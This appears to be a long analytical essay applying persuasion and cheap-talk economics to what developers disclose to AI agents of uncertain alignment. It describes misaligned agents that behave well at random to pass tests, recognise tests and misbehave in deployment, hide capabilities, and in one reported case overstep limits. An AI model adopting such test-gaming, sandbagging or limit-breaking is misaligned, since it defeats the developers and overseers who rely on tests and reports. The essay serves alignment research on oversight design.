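The distribution that puts half its weight on 0.2 and half on 0.8 fails at x = 0.5, where the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.125. The developer's warning passes because the two sides are equal up to x = 0.6, the left side is 0.30 and the right side 0.32 at x = 0.8, and both are 0.5 at x = 1.

When the state is a single number with a continuous prior, these inequalities also show which states the signal pools and which it reveals, as Wang (2026) explains in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*. The signal pools states on each interval where the left side is strictly smaller and reveals them at the remaining points. Wang also restates a result of Arieli and colleagues that greatly narrows the search, which is that there is always a best signal that produces at most two different expectations within each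 pooled interval. If one expectation per interval is enough, the best signal is an interval signal, but if two are needed, the developer may have to accept a lower payoff to keep the rule simple.

### Testing whether a signal is the best possible

In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's best payoff was the height of a string stretched over the graph of V. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) restates this result as a test. A signal is optimal if some straight line, or flat surface when there are more than two states, touches V at every belief the signal produces and lies on or above V everywhere else. For the prosecutor, this line is the sloping part of the string, extended to the right.

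With posterior means, a straight line is usually too much to ask. Mensch and Malik (2023), in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*, explain that a convex function takes its place, one that has to be straight only on the intervals where the signal pools states. The test comes from Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*. In the compact version that *Purchase history and product personalization* (2021) uses, a signal is optimal if there is a convex function p such that

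- p(m) is at least V(m) for every m;
- p(m) equals V(m) at every m that the signal produces;
- the average of p is the same under the signal as under full disclosure.

The third condition holds if p is a straight line on each pooled interval, because replacing several points on a straight line with their average doesn't change their average height.

In the ask-first example, p can be 0 up to 0.6 and 1.5(m − 0.6) above it. This function is flat and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex. It is also never below V. Below 0.8, V is 0 and p is at least 0. At 0.8 both equal 0.3, and p then rises faster than V, reaching 0.6 at m = 1, where V is 0.5. If the developer reveals the stakes below 0.6 and pools those above, the agent's expectation is always either a number below 0.6 or exactly 0.8, and p equals V at all of these values. p is also a single straight line over the pooled interval,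 from 0.6 to 1.

V never lies above p, so the developer's average payoff from any signal cannot exceed the average of p. Since p is convex, that average is highest under full disclosure, where it is 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.12. No signal can therefore give the developer more than 0.12, including random signals and those that mix dangerous tasks with harmless ones. The simple warning gives exactly 0.12, so it is optimal.

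Dworczak and Martini interpret p as a list of prices. In their analogy, the sender is a consumer who owns the prior and spends it on posterior beliefs, which she buys from a firm that can blur the state. In the ask-first example, a task with stakes of 1 has a price of 0.6, although a question about it is worth only 0.5 to the developer. The price is 0.1 higher because the task raises the average stakes of the warned tasks, which lets the developer include more of the less serious ones. A question about a task with stakes of 0.55 is worth 0.05, but including that task would lower the average and lose the developer 0.125, so the developer is better off leaving it out. At stakes of 0.6, the gain and the loss are both 0.1, so the cutoff is 0.6.

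The same reasoning works when the state has more than one part. In Wang's example, a seller's payoff is x₁x₂, the product of a customer's expectations about two qualities, each of which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. This product never exceeds (x₁ + x₂)²/4, a convex function, and equals it when the two expectations are equal. Revealing only the sum of the two qualities always makes the expectations equal, so it is optimal. It gives the seller an average payoff of 0.292, compared with 0.25 for revealing everything or nothing.

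### When the developer does not know the agent's threshold

Few developers could name an agent's threshold exactly. Suppose instead that the developer knows how likely each threshold is, perhaps from records of earlier deployments, and let G(m) be the probability that the threshold is at most m. Suppose also that the developer wants the agent to ask every time and values every question at 1. An agent that expects stakes of m asks if its threshold is no higher than m, so the developer's payoff is simply V(m) = G(m). (A developer that is wrong about G can do much worse than the figures below suggest.)

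Thresholds will often cluster around one typical value, so that their density has a single peak. As m rises, each further step wins over more agents than the one before until m reaches the peak, and fewer after that. The graph of G is therefore S-shaped, growing steeper up to the peak and flattening beyond it.

When V is S-shaped, upper censorship means that the developer reveals the low states, where V is convex, and pools the high ones, where V is concave. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that this signal is optimal whatever the prior density of the states. They also prove the converse, that if V is not S-shaped, there is some prior for which upper censorship is not optimal.

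Suppose G(m) = 3m² − 2m³, whose density peaks at 0.5, and the stakes are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Whether the agent always knows the stakes or never does, it asks on half of all tasks. The developer's best policy is to reveal stakes below 0.25 and pool those above.

The cutoff is 0.25 because raising it from there by a tiny amount d would lose about as many questions as it gains. The stakes of the pooled tasks average 0.625, and G(0.625) is 0.684, so the agent asks on 68.4 percent of them. If the developer takes the least serious tasks out of the pool and reveals their stakes, the agent asks on only 15.6 percent of those tasks, for a total loss of about 0.53d. But the average of the remaining pool rises by d/2, which makes a question slightly more likely on three-quarters of all tasks, for a gain that is also about 0.53d. The gain exceeds the loss at lower cutoffs and is smaller than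 the loss at higher ones.

Altogether the agent asks on 52.6 percent of tasks. The price-function test confirms that no signal does better. The function p equals G up to 0.25 and is then a straight line that touches G at 0.625. Kolotilin and colleagues describe such a function as the payoff of an imaginary third party who likes risk and therefore prefers full disclosure. Under full disclosure she would get the same payoff as the sender gets from upper censorship. The sender's payoff is never higher than hers, so no signal can give him more than upper censorship does.

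Before the agent edits a scratch file, it might read "expected harm 0.1 on our scale". It would read "expected harm above 0.25" both before it edits a report that colleagues will have to correct by hand and before it touches the only copy of a customer's records. After that second message, the agent expects stakes of 0.625, so it has good reason to ask if its threshold is lower. An agent with a higher threshold proceeds, as the theory predicts, and the developer accepts this in order to persuade the others.

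The developer can also do this without writing graded messages. In their application to the media, Kolotilin and colleagues assume that each news outlet supports the government only if the government's quality is above that outlet's standard. The government permits the lenient outlets and bans the strict ones. Citizens then learn the government's exact quality if it is low, and otherwise learn only that it meets the standard of every permitted outlet. A developer could similarly give its agent a set of automatic checks, each of which reports whether the harm exceeds some level, and leave out the checks for levels above 0.25.

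### What the extra questions cost

The overall gain is only 2.6 percentage points, but which agents ask changes a lot. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 now asks on 75 percent of tasks instead of 50 percent. An agent with a threshold above 0.625 never asks, although under full disclosure it would have asked about the most dangerous tasks. With this G, almost 32 percent of agents have thresholds that high. The developer gets more questions in total, but none from its most reluctant agents, even when a mistake would do great harm.

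That trade is good only if every question is worth the same. If each question is instead weighted by the harm at stake, the developer's payoff becomes V(m) = mG(m). This function is also S-shaped, so upper censorship is still optimal, but the best cutoff rises from 0.25 to 0.62. The developer's average payoff is 0.353, compared with 0.350 under full disclosure and 0.25 under no disclosure. A developer who worries mainly about serious harm can therefore do nearly as well by telling the agent everything, which is also much easier to explain.

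The effect is similar if the developer cares about the agent's own goals. Kolotilin and colleagues let the sender's payoff from persuading the receiver be 1 + w(ω − r), where r is the receiver's threshold and w is the weight the sender gives to the receiver's payoff. They show that upper censorship is optimal for every weight and every prior if the logarithm of the threshold density is concave, as it is here and for many familiar distributions. They also show that a higher weight leads to more disclosure. With this G, the cutoff rises from 0.25 at a weight of 0 to 0.42 at 1, 0.56 at 2 and 0.71 at 4.

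As in the courtroom example, a developer who still wants the agent to ask every time should reveal less when the agent is more willing to ask. If every threshold is 20 percent lower, the best cutoff falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and the agent asks on 69.3 percent of tasks, compared with 68.4 percent if it learned nothing and 60 percent if it learned everything. Kolotilin and colleagues prove more generally that the sender reveals less when the receiver's thresholds shift downward.

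Developers may also face limits on how much they can disclose, because their harm ratings are rough, or on how little, because a regulator requires that agents receive certain warnings. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) adds both kinds of limit to the theory. It finds that when V is S-shaped, stricter limits change both the cutoff and how much the sender reveals above it.

Suppose the developer must always disclose whether the stakes exceed 0.75. With the original G, its best policy is to reveal the exact stakes below 0.375, send one warning for stakes between 0.375 and 0.75, and send a graver warning for stakes above 0.75. The agent then asks on 50.5 percent of tasks, so the requirement removes most of the gain from pooling. But after the graver warning the agent expects stakes of 0.875, and the share of agents that never ask falls from almost 32 percent to about 4 percent.

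## The case for telling an agent of unknown alignment little

Upper censorship works when the developer knows roughly how agents respond to what they learn. The agents in the examples above had different thresholds, but all of them became more willing to ask as the expected stakes rose. A developer may not know even that much, because an agent that has behaved well so far may share the developer's goals or may have quite different ones and be waiting for a chance to pursue them. The developer has to choose one disclosure policy for both possibilities.

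In the earlier example, asking causes a loss of 1, failing to ask on a high-stakes task causes a loss of 10, and 30 percent of tasks are high-stakes. Knowing the stakes cut an aligned agent's average loss from 1 to 0.3. A hostile agent, which wants the developer's losses to be as large as possible, never asks if it doesn't know the stakes, and the average loss is 3. If it knows them, it asks only on low-stakes tasks, and the average loss is 3.7. Telling the agent the stakes therefore reduces the average loss by 0.7 if the agent is aligned and increases it by 0.7 if it is hostile.

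The two figures match because the information changes both agents' behaviour on the same tasks. The aligned agent stops asking about low-stakes tasks, and the hostile one starts asking about them. The figures would match in any case where the agent has only two options, so in such cases the developer should reveal the state only if the agent is more likely to be aligned than hostile.

This is worst-case reasoning, in which the developer plans for the most damaging thing a misaligned agent could do instead of guessing what it wants. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a person who takes advice from an AI. The AI reports truthfully with a known probability and otherwise may send any message. If the question is whether a statement is true or false, she should ignore the AI when that probability is below one half. When it is higher, she should generally accept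 moderate reports and treat an extreme report as if it lay at the edge of a "trust region", which limits how far a lie can move her. When there are many possible answers, advice can be worth having even from an AI that is probably misaligned.

The number of possibilities matters when an agent acts for itself. Suppose a machine has stopped for one of ten equally likely reasons, each needing a different repair, and the agent has time for only one repair. Telling an aligned agent the cause raises its chance of success from 10 percent to 100 percent. A hostile agent would leave the machine broken 90 percent of the time even without knowing the cause, so telling it raises the chance of failure by only 10 percentage points. The developer should therefore share the cause unless the agent is more than 90 percent likely to be hostile.

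Now suppose the agent must restart one of ten servers, and restarting one particular server would cause an outage. If the agent doesn't know which one and picks at random, the risk of an outage is 10 percent. Telling it reduces the risk to zero if it is aligned but raises it to 100 percent if it is hostile, so the developer should stay silent if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the agent is hostile. In general, it is fairly safe to tell the agent about a rare solution but not about a rare weak spot.

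### Advice from a friend or a foe

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, work out which facts about patients a designer should share with an AI that may share the designer's goals or oppose them. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment, but not which ones. The designer can give the AI a further attribute of each patient, such as the timing of irregular heartbeats, but does not know how that attribute relates to need. The AI does know, and it reports how common the need is at each value of the attribute. The designer then treats every group in which the reported rate is at least one half.

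An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one can lie only in ways consistent with what the designer already knows. Fudenberg and Liang judge each choice of attribute by its payoffs in the best and worst cases. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the attribute turns out to be as useful as it could be. In the worst case, both the AI and the facts are as unhelpful as possible.

Suppose 40 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute splits the population into groups of 40 and 60 percent. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer's payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the smaller group still contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that nobody in it needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report is consistent with the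 designer's records. The designer treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and gets a payoff of −0.6.

An AI can achieve less by lying about an attribute that splits patients more unevenly. Suppose that only 25 percent of patients need treatment and that the attribute separates 1 percent of them from the other 99 percent. To get the larger group treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of its members need treatment. That would put the overall rate at 49.5 percent or more, but the designer knows it is 25 percent, so the AI can get at most 1 percent of patients treated, whether or not they need it. If half of all patients needed treatment, this check would fail, and the AI could get either group treated.

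When 40 percent need treatment, the lie about the larger group becomes possible once the smaller group makes up 20 percent of patients. The designer then has three policies to consider.

| Policy | Share of patients the attribute separates | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trust | 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Moving from distrust to hedging improves the best case by as much as it worsens the worst case. Moving from hedging to trust gains another 0.2 in the best case but loses 0.4 in the worst. If the designer weights the worst case by the probability that the AI is misaligned, it should trust the AI when that probability is below one-third, hedge when it is between one-third and one-half, and share nothing when it is higher. If fewer than one-third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, there is no range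 in which it should hedge, and the designer switches from trust to distrust when the probability of misalignment reaches one-half, as in the ask-first example.

### Rare groups with a clear need

In these examples, the designer limits only how many patients the AI can single out. The designer can do better by also knowing roughly what an attribute could reveal about patients. Fudenberg and Liang extend the model to let the designer choose attributes with known limits on how strongly they can predict need. When at most a third of patients need treatment and the designer is moderately worried about the AI, the designer should pick attributes that can show for certain that a patient needs treatment, but never that a patient doesn't. Such attributes identify a small group with a clear need and leave the AI unable to tell the other patients apart.

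The group should be small because its size caps the number of patients a misaligned AI can get treated. Pooling everyone else keeps patients whom treatment would help mixed with those it would harm. A misaligned AI would like to find patients whom treatment is sure to harm, but if no attribute distinguishes them, some of the patients it chooses will benefit.

In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), the revised version of the paper, the AI chooses which patients to treat instead of reporting, and the designer fixes how many. A misaligned AI can pick the wrong patients but cannot increase their number. If 40 percent of patients need treatment and 40 percent are treated, the worst case is −0.4 instead of −0.6, and the hedge point is no longer needed. Yet if the attributes can reveal anything at all, fixing the number only limits the designer's exposure, and each unit gained in the best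 case still means a unit lost in the worst.

Fudenberg and Liang give an example in which limiting the attributes improves this exchange. Treatment helps 4/9 of patients, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. If the attributes are unrestricted and the AI treats 4/9 of patients, the best case is 4/9, the worst is −4/9, and the weighted average is −1/9, so the designer would do better to treat nobody.

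Now suppose the designer chooses attributes that can never identify a group in which fewer than a third of patients would benefit, and tells the AI to treat one patient in six. The payoff is 1/6 in the best case, where all of the treated patients benefit, and −1/18 in the worst, where only a third of them do. The weighted average is 1/36, which is the most this designer can get. The best-case gain is now three times the worst-case loss.

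The rule reverses when treatment usually helps. The AI's task is then to find the few patients who should not be treated, so the designer should let the attributes be conclusive evidence of harm but limit how strongly they can indicate benefit. The designer should also rely on the AI most where it is least clear whether to treat. In an example with three age groups, treatment helps 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle group and 1/10 of the oldest. As the designer gives more weight to the worst case, it stops relying on the AI for the oldest group first and for the youngest last. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that designers should control what an AI can be informative about, rather than simply keep it less informed.

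### What carries over to a deployed agent

The designer's problem differs from Bayesian persuasion. In the 2025 version, the AI advises and the designer acts, so the AI is the sender, and unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender, it can lie. The 2026 version is closer to the position of a deployed agent, because the AI chooses the patients itself. But in both versions the hidden facts concern patients, and the AI already knows how the attributes relate to need. A developer who uses persuasion withholds facts about the agent's own situation. The developer knows how its messages relate to those facts, and relies on the agent to draw the right conclusion from a rule the developer has announced.

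Dworczak and Smolin go further and conclude that a person taking advice from an AI should never tell it what she privately knows. She can withhold this because she combines the AI's report with her own information before she acts. A developer can likewise withhold context when a person makes the final decision, but an agent that acts alone must either be given the context or act without it.

The idea that carries over is to choose which facts to share by what a hostile agent could do with them. Suppose the agent is allowed to go ahead without asking on at most 30 percent of tasks. Compared with asking, going ahead leaves the developer 1 unit better off on a low-stakes task and 9 units worse off on a high-stakes one. If the agent knows the stakes of every task, the developer ends up an average of 0.3 units per task better off with an aligned agent. A hostile agent would go ahead on all the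 high-stakes tasks, leaving the developer an average of 2.7 units per task worse off.

The developer could instead label 30 percent of tasks as safe, all of them low-stakes, and say nothing about the others. An aligned agent goes ahead on exactly those tasks and still saves 0.3. A hostile agent must choose among the unlabelled tasks without knowing which are dangerous. Three in seven of them are, so the harm to the developer is about 0.99. The label keeps all of the benefit and removes almost two-thirds of the possible harm. If stakes come in degrees and the developer labels the least serious tasks, the label is an interval signal with a single cutoff.

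The comparison's weak point is Fudenberg and Liang's assumption that a misaligned AI wants the exact opposite of what the designer wants. They leave partial alignment for later work. An agent that merely wants to finish quickly, or that tolerates somewhat more risk than the developer would like, has no use for a list of the most dangerous tasks. Telling such an agent the exact stakes often improves its behaviour, as the earlier calculations showed. Planning for the worst case makes most sense when a single hostile act could do great damage and the developer has little evidence about the agent's goals.

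### Agents that cannot tell a test from the real task

A developer may also withhold a fact to find out whether the agent is aligned. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer that can test an agent on simulated tasks before deciding whether to deploy it. An aligned agent prefers the action the developer wants, and a misaligned agent prefers a different one. If a misaligned agent knows which tasks are tests, it takes the developer's preferred action in all of them and its own preferred action once deployed, so the tests can't distinguish it from an aligned agent.

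Suppose instead that the developer erases the agent's memory after each task and makes the tests look exactly like deployment. The agent then has to behave well with the same probability every time. A misaligned agent will never be deployed if it never behaves well, and will never get what it wants if it always does. Its best plan is to behave well only some of the time, at random, so each additional test gives the developer another chance to catch it.

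Let the misaligned agent's payoff in deployment be R if it misbehaves and −1 if it behaves well, and let it be 0 if the developer does not deploy it. If the developer deploys only after N perfect tests, the agent's best plan is to behave well with probability

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 1 and a single test, γ is 1/4, so the agent passes a quarter of the time. With ten tests, γ rises to about 0.45, but the agent passes all ten only about once in 2,700 attempts. An agent with more to gain is harder to catch. With R = 9, it passes all ten tests 13 percent of the time, though it passes all of a hundred only about once in 100,000 attempts.

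Some developers may be willing to deploy a misaligned agent if it behaves well often enough. Chen and colleagues show that such a developer can require good behaviour in a certain share of the tests rather than all of them. An agent with R = 9 would agree to behave well in almost 90 percent of tests in return for deployment, and it keeps behaving well at that rate because it cannot tell when the tests are over. This works only if the developer can commit to its policy. Otherwise, it can still use the tests to catch misaligned agents, but it cannot benefit from deploying one.

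The developer needs to erase the agent's memory of past tasks unless it can commit to a random number of tests, which can achieve much the same results. Without either, the agent can work out when the last possible test has passed, and a misaligned agent waits until then to misbehave. The developer then learns nothing useful from the tests and has to decide using only its prior belief. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise treats forgetting earlier simulations as a condition for effective testing.

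The agent may notice clues about whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that if each clue the agent might see also turns up in tests with at least some minimum probability, a developer that can commit will still catch almost every misaligned agent, given enough tests. But if one clue appears only in deployment, a misaligned agent can wait for it before misbehaving.

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show how misleading a clean test record can be. They imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned and that passes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random 1 percent of the time, the chance that this one was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could recognise tests, it would pass them all too, and the odds would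 stay even. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. They expect AI systems to get better at telling tests from deployment, which would make it harder for developers to hide the difference.

Hiding whether a task is real also carries a risk that Chen and colleagues' model leaves out, because their aligned agent behaves well either way. Actual agents may overstep their limits when they believe a task is simulated, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the incidents at Anthropic.

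### Hiding facts about people during training

A developer can start withholding information during training. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered this in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He wanted to train a system to answer questions honestly, but it might instead learn to predict what a human would say, which he calls the instrumental policy. In training, this policy earns the same reward as honesty where the human judges are right and a higher reward where they are mistaken. A system that knew very little about people, or about how its training worked, could not easily predict human answers, so honest answers might be simpler for it to learn.

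Christiano mostly rejects the idea. Anything people have made contains some information about how they think, so a system that studies the world will learn about humans even if nobody describes them to it. Training also reveals a good deal, since the system sees which answers people approve of and can work out how they understand the world. Christiano's broader objection is that the method is "security through obscurity", because it depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at finding things out.

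Christiano would prefer methods that work even if the system understands humans and its training well, but would reconsider hiding information if other approaches failed. Christiano is more hopeful about making the training process too complex for the system to reason about, for example by including other AI systems in it, and likens this to hiding a secret key. The comparison suggests that a developer can realistically hide facts such as which tasks have been randomly chosen for human review, because nothing in the agent's surroundings depends on that choice until the review takes place. Hiding that a database is live is harder, because the agent can discover it by looking at the data.

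### What silence costs

Withholding information from an aligned agent does harm, because an agent without context makes worse decisions. But the developer can choose how much to disclose about each subject separately. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) distinguishes between being willing to hand an agent any problem, which requires near-perfect alignment, and handing it particular kinds of problems, which can be worthwhile even if the agent is significantly misaligned. The same distinction applies to facts. Telling an agent which files are backups may improve its work at little risk, even if the developer would never trust it with a list of unpatched servers.

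Silence also doesn't protect the developer from agents that can work out the facts for themselves. Suppose the agent in the ask-first example could discover the stakes of half its tasks by reading file names and logs, and the developer tells it not to look. Only an aligned agent obeys. Silence still lowers the developer's payoff by 0.7 per task if the agent is aligned, but now prevents only 0.35 of harm per task if it is hostile. The developer should then disclose the stakes unless the agent is more than twice as likely to be hostile as aligned.

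Testing may not show the developer how much an agent can infer. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI agent can conceal capabilities it has but cannot fake those it lacks. If that is right, an agent that works out the stakes in a test must have the ability to do so, but one that fails may be hiding that ability.

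## The case for putting honesty first

Hiding which tasks are tests can help a developer find out what an agent wants, but it also gives the agent a reason to doubt other things the developer says. Full disclosure and broad warnings both fail if the agent doesn't believe them. The case for putting honesty first is that a false message may improve behaviour on one task, but it makes the agent less likely to believe any later message it can't tell apart from the false one.

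### Why a model might doubt its developer

Developers often mislead models, usually for good reasons. They test whether a model will misbehave in invented situations because waiting for real ones would be dangerous. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains why a model might then distrust even a sincere message. The model could be in a training exercise or an experiment. It usually can't tell whether a message comes from its developer or from an outsider impersonating the developer. No law forbids defrauding an AI system, and developers have selected, directly or indirectly, everything the model has seen.

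A small share of false warnings can make a signal useless. In the earlier example, a single warning for all stakes above 0.6 made an agent with a threshold of 0.8 ask every time. Suppose the developer also sends that warning in tests where nothing is at stake, and the agent cannot recognise the tests. If one warning in ten comes from a test, the agent expects stakes of 0.72 and stops asking. The developer can get it to ask again by sending real warnings only for stakes above about 0.78, but the developer's payoff per real task then falls from 0.12 to 0.086. If one warning in five comes from a test, the payoff falls to zero, because the agent would ask only if every real warning concerned a task with stakes of 1.

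### What commitment requires

The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the sender keeps to his rule and reports the result truthfully. The receiver can then ignore his motives when she reads a message, because the rule alone fixes what the message means. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the assumption is weaker than it looks. The sender doesn't have to be able to find out everything, because "the state" can mean the most detailed result he can produce. He also doesn't have to stop himself from investigating further, because after the best signal he never gains by generating more information.

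They also list real settings that come close to full commitment. The law sometimes imposes it. In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will report the evidence against the accused anyway. Schools adopt coarse grading policies, and rating agencies fix the procedure by which they score hospitals. Organisations bind themselves, through contracts or reputation, to rules about what they will look at in performance and tenure reviews. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before they enrolled anyone. In a public taste test, the audience sees both the design and the result.

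A developer is most like the school. It can't avoid knowing a good deal about the agent's tasks, but it can adopt a fixed rule for describing them. However, it lacks the outsiders who hold a school to its policy, such as employers who compare graduates from one year to the next. An agent that starts each session without memories can't make a similar comparison unless someone gives it the records.

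The theory is still useful to a developer that cannot commit, because it sets an upper limit on what the developer can gain from communication. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game with the same receiver, including games in which he can lie freely or is penalized for lying. In the example above, therefore, no form of communication could give the developer more than 0.12. If the limit is barely above what full disclosure achieves, a developer has little reason to try anything more elaborate.

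### What an agent can believe without commitment

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study a sender who already knows the state and can send any message without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk. In an equilibrium, neither the sender nor the receiver could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Crawford and Sobel find that in every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the states into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true one.

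The quadratic model shows why. Let ω be the amount of checking the developer wants, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose the agent always prefers to do 0.05 less. A developer that can commit should reveal ω exactly, since a constant offset gives it no reason to hide anything. Its loss is then 0.05², or 0.0025.

Without commitment, the agent can't trust exact reports. If it believed a report of 0.40, it would do 0.35 units of checking, so a developer that wanted 0.40 units would report 0.45. The agent would expect this and discount the report, and the developer would then exaggerate more.

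Coarser messages discourage exaggeration, because a developer that overstates the state must jump to the next interval and may get far too much checking. But the intervals have to be the right size. Suppose the developer promises to report whether ω is in the bottom, middle or top third. The agent responds to "bottom" with 0.117 units of checking and to "middle" with 0.45. If the developer wants 0.3 units, it falsely reports "middle", because 0.45 is closer to 0.3 than 0.117 is.

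The developer will keep to its intervals only if, at each boundary, it likes the two neighbouring responses equally. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, works out what this implies. If the agent wants d less checking than the developer and the boundaries are m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on, then

mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ = (mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁) + 4d.

Each interval must be wider than the one below it by four times the disagreement, d. With d = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 wider than the one below, and three intervals fit between 0 and 1 if the cuts are at 0.133 and 0.467. At the first cut, the agent's two possible responses are 0.017 and 0.25, each 0.117 from what the developer wants. Four intervals would need a total width of more than 1.2, so three is the maximum.

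| Disagreement d | Most intervals the agent can believe | Developer's loss without commitment | Developer's loss, committed full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0184 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0408 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

With a disagreement of 0.05, distrust makes the developer's loss about seven times as large. The agent would lose nothing under full disclosure, but now it loses 0.016 on average because it has to guess where in the interval the state lies. At a disagreement of 0.25, the agent can't believe anything the developer says about the state.

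These intervals look like the ones in upper censorship, but there the developer could reveal more and prefers not to, whereas here it would reveal everything if the agent would believe it. Because the developer is always tempted to exaggerate upwards, its messages are also vaguest at the top of the scale, where it would most want to be precise. Someone who saw only a developer's broad warnings could not tell which of the two reasons explained them.

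Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further conditions, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver does better the closer the two sides' preferences are. But they may not reach that equilibrium. Dean points out that there is always another in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, sends messages at random. A model that had learned to treat all statements about its situation as test material would be in much the same position as that receiver.

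A reputation for honesty can improve communication. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe a model by Wojciech Olszewski in which the sender might be someone who always tells the truth, and any other sender wants to be mistaken for that type. If that wish is strong enough, the only equilibrium is full revelation. They also show that a small chance of messages going astray can make both parties better off on average, for almost every level of disagreement. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. If the sender releases a pigeon in only one of two states, its arrival identifies the state, while its absence leaves the receiver unsure whether the sender released one. That uncertainty can make communication possible where reliable messages would fail.

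### When the agent can check only how often each message is sent

*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a case between full commitment and cheap talk that may suit AI agents better. The receiver can't see how the sender assigns messages but can see how often she sends each one. Employers may not know how a university grades, for example, but they can look up what share of its students get an A. A signal is credible in this sense if the sender could not gain by reassigning messages while keeping their frequencies the same.

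Lin and Liu give two examples with the same numbers as the courtroom. In the first, a dealer has good and bad cars in place of guilty and innocent defendants. If she could commit to a rule for passing cars, she would pass every good one and some of the bad ones, and sell 60 percent of her stock. But only unsold good cars are worth anything to her, so she gains by secretly failing all the good cars and passing the same number of additional bad ones. The buyer would still see 60 percent pass, but he expects the swap and buys nothing. In the second example, a school grades its students by the same rule but values placing a strong student more than a weak one. It would only lose by swapping them, so employers can trust its grades.

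The difference lies in how each party's payoff changes with the state. A payoff u is supermodular if a higher action is worth relatively more in a higher state. Formally, for states θ > θ′ and actions a > a′,

u(θ, a) + u(θ′, a′) ≥ u(θ, a′) + u(θ′, a).

If the sender's payoff has this property, every signal that leads to higher actions in higher states is credible. If the receiver's payoff has it too and there are only two actions, the sender does as well as under full commitment. If the sender's payoff has it strictly and the receiver's has the opposite property, the sender can't credibly convey any useful information.

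The developer's warning in the ask-first example passes this test, because questions become more valuable to both the developer and the agent as the stakes rise. If the developer also warned about tasks between 0.5 and 0.6, warnings would appear on 50 percent of tasks instead of 40, and an agent that knew the frequency would notice. To hide the change, the developer would have to drop the warning from an equal number of more serious tasks. If it moved a warning from a task at 0.9 to one at 0.55, it would lose 0.35.

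The same check makes full disclosure credible in the quadratic model. A developer that exaggerated every report would fail the check by sending too many high numbers and too few low ones. It could misreport and still pass only by swapping reports between tasks, and swapping the reports for two tasks whose states differ by D adds 2D² to its total loss. If the developer wants the agent to ask whatever the stakes, any signal is credible, including the prosecutor's, because the developer doesn't care which tasks carry the warning.

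A developer could still end up in the car dealer's position. Suppose it wants the agent's questions mainly as training data, and its customers mind delays most on serious tasks. It would then prefer the agent to ask about trivial tasks, so with the number of warnings fixed, it would move them from serious tasks to trivial ones. An agent that understood this would ignore the warnings. Complete honesty isn't automatically believable either. Lin and Liu show that in a version of the car market where buyers bid against each other, a committed seller would reveal the quality of every car, but a seller whose buyers see only message frequencies can't credibly tell them anything that raises her profit.

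### Honesty policies for AI systems

In *Being honest with AIs*, published by Redwood Research, Lukas Finnveden proposes rules for when developers should be honest with models. The rules are meant to protect a limited set of conversations, such as those in which a developer offers to pay a model for evidence that it is misaligned, or for doing its best in a capability test. Developers could still deceive models in other settings by tempting them in tests, training them on false information about weapons, and misleading them about safety measures that the models might try to defeat.

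Under the proposal, developers would not fake such offers. They would also choose a string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present, though the string might appear near falsehoods in the raw text used for early training. They would compensate models that come to harm by helping people, especially if someone deceived those models about the choice.

Forethought turned this into a draft company policy, which it calls a rough research note. A pair of tags would mark statements the model can trust. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and the company would filter them out of everything users type. It would also train the model to recognise the real tags and reject imitations. When a commenter on *Being honest with AIs* objected that a single defector could spoil the scheme, Finnveden pointed to this kind of filtering. Such filtering doesn't help much with models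 that outsiders run on their own computers.

Forethought wants the tags to be rare rather than included in every system prompt. The more real sessions carry them, the more likely it is that an untagged session is a test. Suppose a fifth of sessions are tests, which never carry the tags. If the developer tags 1 percent of real sessions, the chance that an untagged session is a test is still about 20 percent. If it tags half the real sessions, the chance rises to a third, and if it tags them all, any untagged session must be a test. So the tags suit a few important facts, such as that a target really belongs to a live company, better than routine messages about stakes.

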